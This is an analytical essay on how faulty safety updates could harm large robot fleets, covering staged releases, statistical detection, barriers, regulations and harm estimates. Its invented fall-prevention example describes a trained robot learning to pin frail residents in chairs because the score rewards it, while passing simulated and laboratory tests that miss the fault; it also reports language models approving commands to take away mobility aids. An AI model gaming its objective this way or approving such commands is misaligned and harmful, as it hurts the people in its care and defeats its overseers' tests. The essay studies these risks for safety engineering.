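The closest research tested language models as decision-makers for robots, without retraining them. Lindahl (2025) reports that in a study by researchers at King's College London, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham, every model approved at least one command that could lead to serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user, which people who depend on these aids compared to having a leg broken. The study tested the models' answers to described situations, so it does not show how often a finished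 robot, with force limits and other controls, would carry out such a command. But it suggests that makers should not rely on a language model to recognise that restricting someone's movement is harmful.

### An example: robots that prevent falls

This example and its numbers are invented. A maker has 100,000 humanoids in the homes of frail older people. Falls are the residents' most common serious accident, so the maker retrains the shared model to prevent them. In simulation, the robot loses 100 points whenever a person falls and 0.1 points whenever it touches somebody. The small penalty is meant to discourage unnecessary contact.

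When an unsteady person begins to stand, the robot can watch, offer an arm or press the person back into the chair:

| Robot's action | Chance of a fall | Average points lost to falls | Points lost to touching | Total lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Watch | 2% | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Offer an arm | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Hold the person in the chair | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Holding a person in place loses the fewest points, so training makes it more likely. The engineers never asked for restraint, but they gave the same score whether a person chose to stay seated or the robot kept them there.

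They could add a penalty for overriding somebody's wishes. With a penalty of 1 point, holding would cost 1.1 points and offering an arm only 0.6, so the robot would offer an arm. But for a resident with a 2% chance of falling even with help, the arm would cost 2.1 points, and holding would be the better choice again. In general, if *q* is the chance of a fall with an arm to lean on and *c* is the penalty for overriding the person, the robot does best by holding when:

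*100 × q > c*

With *c* at 1, the robot would restrain everyone whose risk is above 1%. The penalty would keep it from restraining the steadier residents but not the frailest, who bruise and break bones most easily.

The update passes its tests. The simulated people sit back as soon as they feel pressure on their shoulders, because the programmers modelled how people stand up but not how they struggle. In the laboratory, healthy volunteers play the residents. Most stand up without wobbling, so the robot leaves them alone, and the few who wobble politely sit down when it presses them back. The force sensors record gentle contact. Reviewers watching the videos see a hand on a shoulder and label it support. Falls drop sharply in both sets of tests.

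A person who insists on getting up triggers the fault. A resident who needs the toilet at night pushes against the robot's hand, and the robot pushes back harder, up to its force limit. She twists sideways to get free and might tear her skin or break a wrist on the arm of the chair. If she slides down while the robot's forearm is across her chest, she might be unable to breathe.

Suppose each resident stands up eight times a day within the robot's reach, and the robot holds the person in 5% of cases. The fleet then holds people 40,000 times a day. If residents resist one hold in 100, there are 400 struggles a day, and if one struggle in 20 causes an injury, the update injures 20 people a day. If residents had been given an arm to lean on instead, about 200 of those 40,000 attempts to stand (0.5%) would have ended in a fall. If one fall in ten causes an injury, the update also prevents 20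 injuries a day.

The update has therefore not made residents safer on average, but the maker's figures show 200 fewer falls a day. Relatives and nurses may attribute a new bruise to another fall, particularly if the resident has dementia and cannot explain what happened. Residents who spend more time sitting also lose leg strength, which raises their risk of falling when no robot is nearby. A trial in 1,000 homes would produce only one or two injuries a week, few enough to miss.

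So far, the struggles happen one at a time, but an earthquake warning would make many residents try to leave their homes in the same minute. If 10,000 of the robots were in the affected region and held 5% of the people in their care, they would trap 500 people in their chairs.

Several things could prevent this. Many household robots are too weak to restrain an adult, and a separate safety circuit could make the arms yield whenever a person pushes back. An experienced nurse on the review team would probably ask about restraint straight away, because care homes have dealt with the temptation to restrain people for decades. The example requires the maker to omit all of these safeguards and also choose a poor score and unrealistic test subjects. But those last two mistakes could easily occur together, because the same people might design both the score and the tests, based on the same idea of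 what happens when somebody stands up.

### Asimov's rule against harm through inaction

In his 1942 story "Runaround", the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots a First Law that forbids them to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The inaction clause would lead a robot to the behaviour in the example, since standing up is risky and the robot can prevent it. Asimov's Second Law makes robots obey people unless this conflicts with the First, so it would not help a resident who said "let go of me".

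Asimov recognised the problem in "Little Lost Robot", from 1947, in which researchers have to work briefly in radiation that does them little harm, and their robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The researchers obtain some robots without the inaction clause. Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist in the stories, warns that a modified robot could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Dropping the weight would not break the shortened law, because the robot could still prevent the injury, and without the inaction clause, neither would failing to catch it.

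Both versions of the law are safety measures, but each has its own fault. With the clause, robots interfere with risks that people have good reason to take, while robots without it may stand by during an accident they could easily prevent. Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in the same year, describes a more extreme form of the first fault. Its robots have orders to guard people from harm, and they gradually forbid almost everything that makes life worth living.

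The comparison has limits, because Asimov's robots reason from a written law. The fall-prevention robots run a trained model, whose billions of numbers make them likely to hold anyone who starts to stand up, so an engineer can't fix them by deleting a sentence about inaction. The maker would have to change the score, retrain the model and check that the robots no longer held people this way.

Household robots would be better suited to a narrower duty to offer help and let go when the person pulls away. Some residents would fall as a result. Most adults are entitled to take that risk, but the rule is harder to defend when a person with severe dementia is about to walk into traffic, and a human carer would probably intervene. A robot trained to prevent falls may also cause one if it releases someone halfway out of a chair, so it would need to let go carefully.

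## Detecting and stopping a bad update

An update can pass every laboratory test and still hurt people, as the update to the fall-prevention robots would. A staged release gives the maker another chance to find the fault before most of the fleet has it. Whether the maker finds it depends on how often the fault causes harm, how many hours the first robots work, and whether anything triggers the fault in that time.

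### How many robot-hours it takes to see a fault

Suppose a fault causes *λ* harmful events per robot-hour, at random moments, and the robots in a pilot work *W* robot-hours in total. The average number of events in the pilot is *λW*, and the chance of at least one is:

*Chance of at least one event = 1 − e*^(−*λW*)

For a 95% chance, *λW* has to be about 3, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. The pilot therefore needs *3/λ* robot-hours. If the fault does harm once in 100,000 robot-hours, the pilot needs 300,000 robot-hours, or 1,000 robots working 300 hours each.

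This is enough only if somebody notices the event and connects it with the update. If owners report one event in four, the pilot needs four times as many hours. It needs even more if similar accidents also happen without the update. Suppose people normally fall near a robot once in 100,000 robot-hours, and an update doubles that rate. A 300,000-hour pilot would then have about six falls instead of three, but even without the fault, one such pilot in 12 would have six or more by chance. The maker would need roughly 1.7 million robot-hours to detect the doubling with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it.

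Even a large pilot misses rare faults. If 10,000 robots each work four hours a day for 30 days, they complete 1.2 million robot-hours. A fault that kills once in 100 million robot-hours has only a 1.2% chance of killing anyone in that time. In a fleet of 100 million robots, far larger than any today, it would kill about four people a day. The table adds a second stage of a million robots, also lasting 30 days.

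| Robot-hours per death | Chance of a death with 10,000 robots | Chance of a death with 1 million robots | Deaths per day with 100 million robots |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 4,000 |
| 1 million | 70% | over 99.9% | 400 |
| 10 million | 11% | over 99.9% | 40 |
| 100 million | 1.2% | 70% | 4 |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 11% | 0.4 |

If nobody dies in the smaller pilot, the maker can be 95% confident only that the fault kills less than once per 400,000 robot-hours. A fault that kills at just under that rate would kill almost 1,000 people a day in the full fleet.

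The full fleet would expose the rarer faults quickly if people recognised them. But if each of the 100 million robots served a household of three, about 6,000 people in those households would die on an ordinary day. Four more deaths would not be noticeable in that total, so investigators would have to discover that a robot had contributed to an individual death.

Counting near misses makes a pilot more sensitive and can reveal a fault without anyone dying. If a fault causes one death per 100 million hours and 100 recorded near misses for each death, the pilot of 1.2 million hours has a 70% chance of revealing it.

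However, the recordings need enough detail to distinguish stopping a robot needlessly from failing to stop it when necessary. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that logs that record both simply as failures can make software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to read them cautiously. They also explain why a new stop rule is hard to judge. If a car brakes and nothing happens, it may have avoided a crash or braked for no reason, so analysts have to simulate what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

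### Why dormant faults escape a pilot

Doubling the number of robots in a pilot doubles the number of chances to see a fault only if the robots encounter its trigger independently. If the trigger is the clock change at the end of summer time, a June pilot will miss the fault whether it has 10,000 robots or ten million. A 30-day pilot at a random time of year has an 8% chance of including any particular annual date.

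A small pilot in many places can likewise reveal more than a large one in a single place. Suppose only a citywide power cut triggers a fault, and such power cuts happen in each city once every ten years on average. A 30-day pilot in one city has a 0.8% chance of including a power cut, however many robots are in it. Spreading the same number of robots over 50 cities with separate power supplies raises the chance to 34%.

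In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) similarly warn against using summer driving to predict safety in winter. They add that a single test vehicle cannot sample all the regions where the later fleet will work.

Engineers can create some triggers themselves, for example by setting a robot's clock forward, disconnecting its server, or sending the same rare image to 1,000 robots. This would be the best way to test a new safe state, because a fault in it would otherwise not appear until an emergency. But engineers can create only the triggers they think of, and tests had covered neither CrowdStrike's missing value nor Volvo's long descent. If a trigger they missed reaches every robot at once, the first visible failure can involve the whole fleet.

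### How much a good record is worth after an update

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to prove extreme reliability by testing alone. Software that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions must run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it fails, whereas makers often point to millions of hours of safe operation. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies day and night would wait 114 years, on average, for the first failure.

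Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and found that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. Each fault was rarer than the last and took longer to find, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

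A very large fleet could collect the hours much faster. At four hours a day, 100 million robots complete ten billion robot-hours in 25 days. But the public would be taking part in the test, and a new version would need to be tested again.

Bishop and colleagues calculate a system's confidence horizon, which is how much longer it can operate before the risk of an accident passes a chosen limit. This is a more modest aim than proving the system safe for its whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies similar reasoning to aircraft. A regulator initially needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and their safe flights then support confidence in the larger fleet that will fly in the next six.

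The calculation starts with *P*, the assessor's confidence before operation that the software contains no dangerous fault. Let *x* be the chance that faulty software would have got through the past period without an accident, and let *k* be the amount of future operation as a multiple of past operation. Faulty software would get through both periods with probability *x*^(*k*+1), so after a safe past period:

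*Chance of no future accident = [P + (1 − P) x*^(*k*+1)*] / [P + (1 − P) x]*

Nobody knows *x*, so the assessor uses the value that gives the lowest result, which is about 95% when initial confidence is 92% and *k* is 5. Two safe months therefore support another ten months of operation, if the fleet stays the same size.

A growing fleet reaches the horizon sooner. If a factory adds robots at a constant rate, the fleet's total operating time grows with the square of its age. That total reaches six times its current value when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age, so two safe months support only about three more.

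A staged release usually grows much more abruptly. With *k* at 5, a pilot of 1.2 million robot-hours supports another six million, which a fleet of 100 million robots would use up in 22 minutes. To stay within the horizon, the maker could expand the release from 10,000 robots to 50,000, then to 300,000, and so on in stages of equal length. The last robots would get the update in the seventh stage.

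This calculation gives the same result whether each stage lasts a day or a month, because it depends only on the ratio of future to past operation. But a month-long stage is far more likely to include a rare trigger. The formula assumes that past and future operation contain the same mix of conditions, and that accidents happen independently. It also needs a high value of *P*, which Bishop and colleagues consider plausible for simple safety monitors in controlled places but not for the main software of a self-driving car. A 5% risk of one accident may be tolerable if the accident involves one robot, but not if one trigger could cause accidents across the whole fleet.

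The formula also assumes that the software stays the same. Bishop and colleagues accept evidence from an earlier version only if the maker convincingly shows that the change has not made the system less safe. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated how much rests on that condition. If the old version's probability of failure is *p*, and the assessor has confidence *c* that the new version is no worse, the new version's expected probability of failure is at most:

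*c × p + (1 − c)*

The second term allows for a worse version that fails every time. Suppose the old version failed once in a million uses, and the assessor is 99% sure that the update did not make the software worse. The worst case is then about one failure in 100 uses, or 10,000 times the old rate, so a small doubt about the update can outweigh an excellent record. This limit is very pessimistic for an update that has had any testing, because a few hundred tests would rule out software that always fails.

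An assessor cannot treat the old version's record as the new version's, even when the update is certain to be an improvement. Littlewood and colleagues prove this in general. In an invented example, the old software had a 50% chance of containing no fault and a 50% chance of failing once in 100 uses. The update makes any fault cause failures a tenth as often, so the new version fails at most once in 1,000 uses. It then passes 500 tests. An assessor who applied the old odds to the new version would conclude that the fault is almost certainly absent, because a fault that causes a failure once in 100 uses would probably have shown up. But there is still a 38% chance that the fault is present, and the expected failure rate is almost six times what the assessor calculated.

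Evidence gathered before a change still has some value afterwards. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, modelled a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. They assumed 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. In their example, 1,000 safe winter scenarios replaced about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter evidence eventually made almost no difference. They leave software updates to future work. The ratio of roughly eight to one is therefore only a hint for updates, and a retrained model might differ from its predecessor more than summer does from winter.

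In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that some uncertainty will remain when a maker releases a system based on machine learning. They argue that the risk can still be tolerable if the system's expected safety is acceptable and feedback after release quickly reduces the uncertainty. For a fleet, this works only if the maker can also act on the feedback in time.

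### Barriers that the same update can remove

Several barriers can limit the harm once a bad update is on the robots. If four barriers each fail independently for one bad update in ten, all four fail for one in 10,000. But if one bad update in 1,000 also disables all four at once, they all fail for about 11 in 10,000. Most of the risk then comes from the shared cause, as it does with identical robots.

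| Barrier | How it can fail | Can the same update change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | the robot cannot start or connect | yes, if it replaces the program that installs updates |
| Remote stop | no connection, or stopping is itself dangerous | yes, if the main software carries out the command |
| Separate safety controller | the main software makes an error the controller cannot recognise | no, if the controller has its own processor and the update cannot write to it |
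| Force and speed limits | the harm needs little force or speed | yes, if software sets them; no, if the motors are too weak to exceed them |
| Several software versions in service | the fault is in a part they all share | yes, if it goes to every version |

**Rollback** depends on the part of the robot that installs software, so a careful maker would leave that part out of ordinary updates. It would also practise rollback on the pilot robots, since a new version may convert maps or settings into a form the old one cannot read. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, note that shutting down or changing a fleet may require physical work in many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If 1% of a fleet of 100 million robots could not restart, 10,000 technicians each repairing five a day would need 20 days.

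**Remote stop** works faster, but only on robots that receive the command. A maker can instead program each robot to stop unless a server renews its permission every few minutes. Then a robot that loses its connection stops, but a server failure stops the whole fleet, including robots that people depend on. Alt and colleagues also note that permanent connections create security and privacy risks. An intruder who could send the stop command could halt every robot that obeys it.

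**Separate safety controllers** are the strongest of these barriers if they are really separate. Salako and Muhammad describe a common arrangement in which one channel proposes a movement, a second checks it, and a third can bring the vehicle to a safer state. The checker can be much simpler than the software it checks. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a program that only brings a car to a safe stop might need no machine learning, so engineers could verify it with conventional methods.

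An update to the driving model can make a checker less effective even if the checker itself hasn't changed. Bishop and colleagues explain that nobody can measure how well a checker works independently of the particular vehicle it protects. Suppose the old driving model gave 1,000 dangerous commands a day across a fleet, and the checker blocked 990 of them. A new model gives only 100, but the checker cannot recognise half of them. The number that get through rises from 10 to 50 a day, even though the new model makes a tenth as many mistakes. The maker should therefore test the model and checker together whenever either changes.

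**Limits on force and speed** are often settings that an update can change. Raising a speed limit from 0.5 to 1 metre per second quadruples the energy of a collision. A small motor or a mechanical clutch gives better protection, because no update can make it stronger. But even a weak robot can block an exit or give somebody the wrong medicine, and a heavy humanoid can fall on someone even when its motors are off.

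**Running several software versions** can limit how many robots share a fault. A maker might keep a tenth of the fleet on the previous version for three months after each release. If the new version fails, the robots on the previous version can keep working, and comparing the two groups makes an increase in accidents easier to see. However, the robots on the previous version get repairs later. CrowdStrike's customers had this protection for the company's main program, but the faulty file went to all versions.

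An example from Butler and Finelli shows why tests cannot establish that the versions fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in any given hour is about one in ten billion. If the true chance were one in ten million, a thousand times higher, engineers could test them for 100 years and would probably still see no joint failure.

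### When waiting is also dangerous

Universal Robots' *SAFETY NOTICE* (2025) describes a fault in a safety function of two of the company's industrial robot arms, the UR20 and UR30. The company found in its own tests that the safety control system could stop the arm too harshly when it registered an internal fault under extreme conditions. Each of these stops damages the joint, and the damage can accumulate until the joint fails catastrophically. A person within reach could then suffer serious injury or death.

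The notice, dated 6 March 2025, covers versions 5.15.0 to 5.21.0 of the control software PolyScope and versions 10.6.0 to 10.7.0 of the newer PolyScope X. Universal Robots knew of no joint that had failed in this way. It told customers to install version 5.21.2 or 10.7.1, which prevent the harsh stops and detect joints that are about to fail. Version 5.12, which the company supports for longer than its ordinary releases, does not have the fault. Customers who had stayed on it were safer in this respect than those with newer software, although they may have lacked other fixes.

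The company did not say which change had introduced the fault, so the case is not evidence that a safety update caused it. It does show that a protective action, in this case a harsh stop, can create a new danger by wearing out the machine. A rollback would have prevented further harsh stops but could not have repaired a damaged joint.

Quick repair matters more when damage accumulates than with a fault whose risk stays constant. If the daily risk starts at zero in a new arm and rises in proportion to its use, waiting four weeks for a repair leads to 16 times as much expected harm as waiting one week. In an older arm, the risk may already be high on the first day.

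But this repair changes how an arm stops, and a mistake there could injure somebody. If a gentler stop took a tenth of a second longer, an arm moving at 1 metre per second could travel up to 10 centimetres further. The maker would want to measure the extra distance on several arms with different loads before sending the software to every factory.

Keeping people out of the arms' reach would allow time for both. It requires no new software and removes most of the danger, though it stops work that people and robots do together. With no known failures and people at a distance, a staged release over a few weeks would be reasonable. If joints had begun to break beside workers, customers should have switched the arms off until they had the repair.

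Universal Robots left the installation to its customers and asked them to confirm by email that they had received the notice. Ignoring the notice would void the warranty. This method protects against a bad update because no single command changes every robot at once, but the old fault remains in some robots until the last customer installs the update.

### What the rules require

Cars have the most detailed rules. UN Regulation No. 156, in force since January 2021, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing updates. They must record which software each vehicle type uses, check that an update is compatible with the vehicle, and assess whether it affects safety or any approved system. If an over-the-air update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation has applied to all new cars in the European Union since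 July 2024. The United States does not require this approval and relies largely on recalls after a defect appears.

The duty to recover from a failed update applies when the installation goes wrong. It would not help with an update that installs correctly but contains a dangerous rule, as in the Volvo case.

On 28 February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened the rules on connected cars in a joint notice. Manufacturers must file over-the-air updates with the ministry before release and may not use them to hide defects. An update that removes a defect counts as a recall, which they must report to the market regulator. A mandatory national standard for vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Advance filing gives the authorities a record of what each update was meant to do, but officials reading a description are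 unlikely to find a fault that the manufacturer's engineers missed.

For most other robots in Europe, the main law will be the Machinery Regulation, due to replace the current directive on 20 January 2027. It requires machines to record changes to their software and to keep a log of safety-software versions for five years after each upload. That would help investigators connect an injury with an update. Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess its safety. But a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer had not foreseen or planned it, so the manufacturer's own planned updates may not count.

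Most duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 2026. They will have to provide security updates without delay and, where technically feasible, separately from new functions. This separation should help, because a small update is easier to test and reverse. Many consumer products will install security updates automatically by default, though users will be able to opt out or postpone them. The Act's preamble makes an exception for industrial settings where an automatic update could disrupt operations. Household robots may therefore receive urgent updates faster than factory robots, and with fewer people watching.

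None of these rules appears to limit how much of a fleet can receive an update on the first day, so a maker could comply with them and still send new software to every robot at once. A limit would need an exception for emergencies, because releasing a repair in stages leaves the last robots exposed the longest.

Humanoids do not yet have their own international safety standard. ISO 25785-1, in preparation, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, including those on two legs. These robots can fall when they lose power, so the standard will have to address what counts as a safe stop. A later update could change how every robot that meets the standard stops. Humanoids in homes would need further rules, because the standard is limited to industrial robots.

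## Estimates of harm for fleets of different sizes

If a maker can send a faulty update to every robot on the first day, the size of the fleet sets an upper limit on the damage. The formulas for people endangered, harmed and killed use that size to produce rough estimates. Most of the other inputs are guesses, so each one below is labelled as measured (somebody has counted it), forecast (somebody has predicted it) or assumed (a round number chosen for the calculation).

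### Five fleets

The smallest of the five fleets is Waymo's 4,488 driverless cars. The next smallest has 50,000 humanoid robots, Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments in 2026. Treating these robots as one fleet is an assumption, because many companies make them and even Agibot had built only 20,000 by September.

The third fleet consists of household cleaning robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks writes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he co-founded has put 55 million of them in homes. Many of those have since worn out, and different models run different software, so the calculation assumes that 30 million share a fault. The last two fleets, of 100 million and one billion household humanoids, do not exist. The calculation assumes that each fleet runs a single learned model.

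| Fleet | Robots (*N*) | Hours in use per day (*t*) | People within reach of each robot (*r*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robotaxis | 4,488 (measured) | 16 (assumed) | 200 (assumed) |
| Humanoids sold in 2026 | 50,000 (forecast) | 8 (assumed) | 10 (assumed) |
| Cleaning robots | 30 million (assumed) | 1 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
| Household humanoids | 100 million (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |
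| Household humanoids | 1 billion (assumed) | 4 (assumed) | 3 (assumed) |

The estimates for the cars and humanoids use the same two hypothetical faults, with assumed values throughout. The steady fault injures one person per 100,000 robot-hours until the maker contains it after two days. The other fault occurs once in every robot and injures one person for every thousand robots. For both faults, one in a hundred injured people dies. The cleaning robots are too weak for these rates to make sense, so their estimates come from a separate calculation below.

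| Fleet | People endangered | Injured by a steady fault | Injured by a fault that acts once | Killed by a fault that acts once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4,488 robotaxis | up to 900,000 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 0.04 |
| 50,000 humanoids | up to 500,000 | 8 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 30 million cleaning robots | 90 million | 0.6 | 300 | 30 |
| 100 million household humanoids | 300 million | 8,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion household humanoids | 3 billion | 80,000 | 1 million | 10,000 |

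For 100 million household humanoids, the steady fault has 100 million × 4 × 2 = 800 million robot-hours to act. At one injury per 100,000 hours, it injures 8,000 people. The fleet endangers 300 million people, which is enough to meet the mildest reading of the claim that a mistaken safety update could endanger hundreds of millions. But the steady fault injures only one in 37,500 of those people, and a fault that acts once injures one in 3,000.

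In Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven by June 2026. At an assumed average of 15 mph, that distance would take about 18 million hours, which works out to one such crash per 312,000 hours. A fault that seriously injured someone every 100,000 hours, the steady rate assumed here, would therefore make a robotaxi about three times as dangerous as a human driver. Few people would accept such a car, but if Waymo's whole fleet had the fault for two days, it would probably seriously injure one or two people.

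### What it would take to kill 100 million people

To kill 100 million people, a fleet of 100 million household humanoids would have to kill an average of one person per robot, which is a third of everyone living with them. A steady fault would have two days to do this and would have to cause one death per eight hours of each robot's operation, whereas the assumed rate is one death per ten million hours. If the fault acts only once, one robot in 100,000 is assumed to kill someone, which is too few by a factor of 100,000.

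A much worse fault would still fall far short if it did not direct the robots at people. Imagine an update that makes every robot in use at a certain moment swing its arms as hard as it can. At four hours a day, only one robot in six is in use. If half of those have somebody within reach, one in ten of those hits the person, and one blow in 20 is fatal, the share of robots that kill is:

*1/6 × 1/2 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/2,400*

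The update would kill about 42,000 people, which would make it one of the deadliest technological accidents in history. But the robots would have to be about 2,400 times as deadly to kill 100 million people.

Some of those robots would keep swinging, but the people nearby would get out of the way, shut a door or press the off switch. A robot that moves at random would not follow them, and its battery would eventually run down. People in other homes would soon hear the news. For the average to reach one death per robot, most robots would have to reach and fatally injure a person, and some would have to kill more than one to make up for the robots that were switched off or in empty rooms.

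In 2007, a single robotic anti-aircraft cannon swung wildly and killed nine South African soldiers, possibly because of a software failure, according to Schneier on Security's *On Robots Killing People*. But that machine was a loaded weapon, and household robots have nothing comparable.

A training error, such as the force penalty with the wrong sign, could in principle make robots seek people out, but testers would have to miss it. The average blow from a malfunctioning robot is of little use for estimating the harm from deliberate attacks or from the loss of services that people need to survive.

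Ten million deaths, the threshold Bostrom and Cirkovic propose for a global catastrophe, would be easier to reach. One robot in ten would have to kill someone if the fleet had 100 million robots, or one in 100 if it had a billion.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time for the 100 million household humanoids, first making it ten times smaller and then ten times larger. Two inputs can't vary that much, because a day has only 24 hours, a harmful event injures at least one person, and a robot in a household of three can injure at most three people at home.

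| Input changed tenfold | Injured by a steady fault (8,000 before the change) | Injured by a fault that acts once (100,000 before the change) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of robots (*N*) | 800 to 80,000 | 10,000 to 1 million |
| Hours in use (*t*), at most 24 | 800 to 48,000 | no change |
| Rate of harmful events (*λ*) | 800 to 80,000 | does not apply |
| Containment time (*T*) | 800 to 80,000 | no change |
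| Chance of harm when the fault acts (*p*) | does not apply | 10,000 to 1 million |
| People injured each time (*h*), from 1 to 3 | 8,000 to 24,000 | 100,000 to 300,000 |

The share of injured people who die, *f*, affects only the estimated number of deaths. Raising or lowering it tenfold gives a range of 8 to 800 deaths for the steady fault and 100 to 10,000 for the fault that acts once.

The formulas multiply most of the inputs, so doubling any one of those doubles the estimated harm, but some are harder to estimate than others. A maker knows roughly how many robots it has and how long people use them each day. Containment times vary far more. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, while Waymo restricted freeway driving 38 days after the first work-zone incident, about 700 times as long. Volvo took 34 days from the first report of its brake defect to the recall. If the maker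 of the 100 million humanoids took 34 days to contain the steady fault, the fault would injure 136,000 people instead of 8,000.

The estimated rate of harm, *λ*, could be wrong by even more, because one software fault might injure somebody every 1,000 hours and another once in a billion hours. So *λ* matters most for a steady fault, followed by containment time, while *p* matters most for a fault that acts once.

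Errors in several inputs can also multiply. If *p* and *f* are both ten times worse than assumed, the fault that acts once kills 100,000 people with a fleet of 100 million robots and a million people with a fleet of a billion. Even the larger figure is a tenth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold.

### Why large fleets find faults sooner but suffer more

Containing a fault means noticing it and then stopping it. A large fleet shortens only the time needed to notice it, an effect that the two-day containment time doesn't show.

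Suppose the maker starts to act after five reports of injury, and owners report one injury in four. About 20 people are then hurt before the maker notices, however many robots there are. Once it has noticed, it needs two days to stop the fleet. The number of people harmed is:

*H = 20 + N × t × λ × R*

*R* is the response time in days. With four hours of use a day and one injury per 100,000 robot-hours, the results are:

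| Robots | Time until 20 people are injured | Injured during the response | Total injured |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50,000 | 10 days | 4 | 24 |
| 1 million | 12 hours | 80 | 100 |
| 100 million | 7 minutes | 8,000 | 8,020 |
| 1 billion | 43 seconds | 80,000 | 80,020 |

In fleets of more than about 250,000 robots, more people are injured during the response than before it. The maker of a small fleet should therefore work on noticing faults, for example by making it easy for owners to report an injury, while the maker of a very large fleet gains more by stopping its robots faster. In the fleet of 100 million, cutting the response from two days to two hours would reduce injuries during that period from 8,000 to about 330.

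Seven minutes is too optimistic, because injured people would go to hospital before contacting the manufacturer, and someone would then have to connect their reports with the update. A fleet of 100 million robots would injure about 170 more people for each extra hour.

Fleet size also changes how much the rate of harm matters. If the fault were ten times rarer, the maker of 50,000 robots would need 100 days to notice it, and about 20 people would still be hurt. In the fleet of 100 million, the total would fall from 8,020 to 820.

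None of this helps with a fault that acts in every robot at once. The 100,000 injuries would happen before anyone could respond, and nobody would get a warning from the size of the fleet. A staged release would still help if the update itself triggered the fault. If the maker sent the update to one robot in a hundred first and stopped there, about 1,000 people would be injured.

### Cleaning robots and battery fires

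A 4 kg cleaning robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has about 0.2 joules of kinetic energy. A 60 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops 90 cm in a fall releases about 530 joules, almost 3,000 times as much. The cleaner can hardly injure anyone by hitting them, but it could trip someone, particularly on a stair landing. If a fault caused one injury from tripping per 100 million robot-hours (an assumed rate), 30 million cleaners working an hour a day would cause an average of 0.6 injuries in two days.

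Larger humanoids can also do more harm. The robots in many videos are about half the height of an adult, and Brooks warns against judging full-size ones by them. Doubling every dimension makes a robot eight times as heavy, and it needs at least eight times as much energy for the same movements. A fall would release about 16 times as much energy, because the extra weight also drops twice as far. Brooks adds that when a walking robot loses its balance, its motors add energy, so its legs can swing out forcefully as it falls. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot.

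The battery could make a weak robot dangerous. If a lithium-ion cell charges past its limit, metallic lithium can build up inside and cause a short circuit. The short heats the cell until its materials react and give off more heat, and the escaping gas may ignite. In some robots, software sets the charging limits, and an update can change them. A safety update might even do this on purpose, for example by making robots charge for longer so that they don't run out of power on a stair landing.

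If a charging fault set fire to one battery in 10,000, there would be 3,000 fires among the 30 million robots. If one fire in ten injured one person, 300 people would be hurt, and if a tenth of them died, there would be 30 deaths. These inputs are all assumed, and they could easily be too high, because many batteries have a separate circuit that cuts off charging when the voltage is too high, whatever the main software does. To cause fires, the fault would have to affect batteries without that circuit, or keep the voltage just below the cutoff and damage the cells slowly.

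Ordinary safe states could make this fault worse, because many cleaning robots respond to a problem by returning to the dock where they charge. A remote command to stop work and go home would put the whole fleet on its chargers, possibly while the owners were asleep. The maker would need a command that stops charging, and a message asking owners to unplug the dock would be a sensible backup. In a block of flats, a fire also endangers neighbours who do not own a robot, so three people per robot may be too low an estimate.

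### How little past deaths reveal

Layne (2023), in *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, identified 41 deaths. He searched descriptions of fatal accidents for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. In 34 of the 41 cases the robot was stationary, and at least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance on the robot. Layne thinks the search probably missed some deaths.

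The count also depends on what researchers call a robot. According to EHS Today, NIOSH had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, a shorter period. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that robot injuries have no standard classification code, which makes it hard to find out how often they happen. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents that injured operators between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

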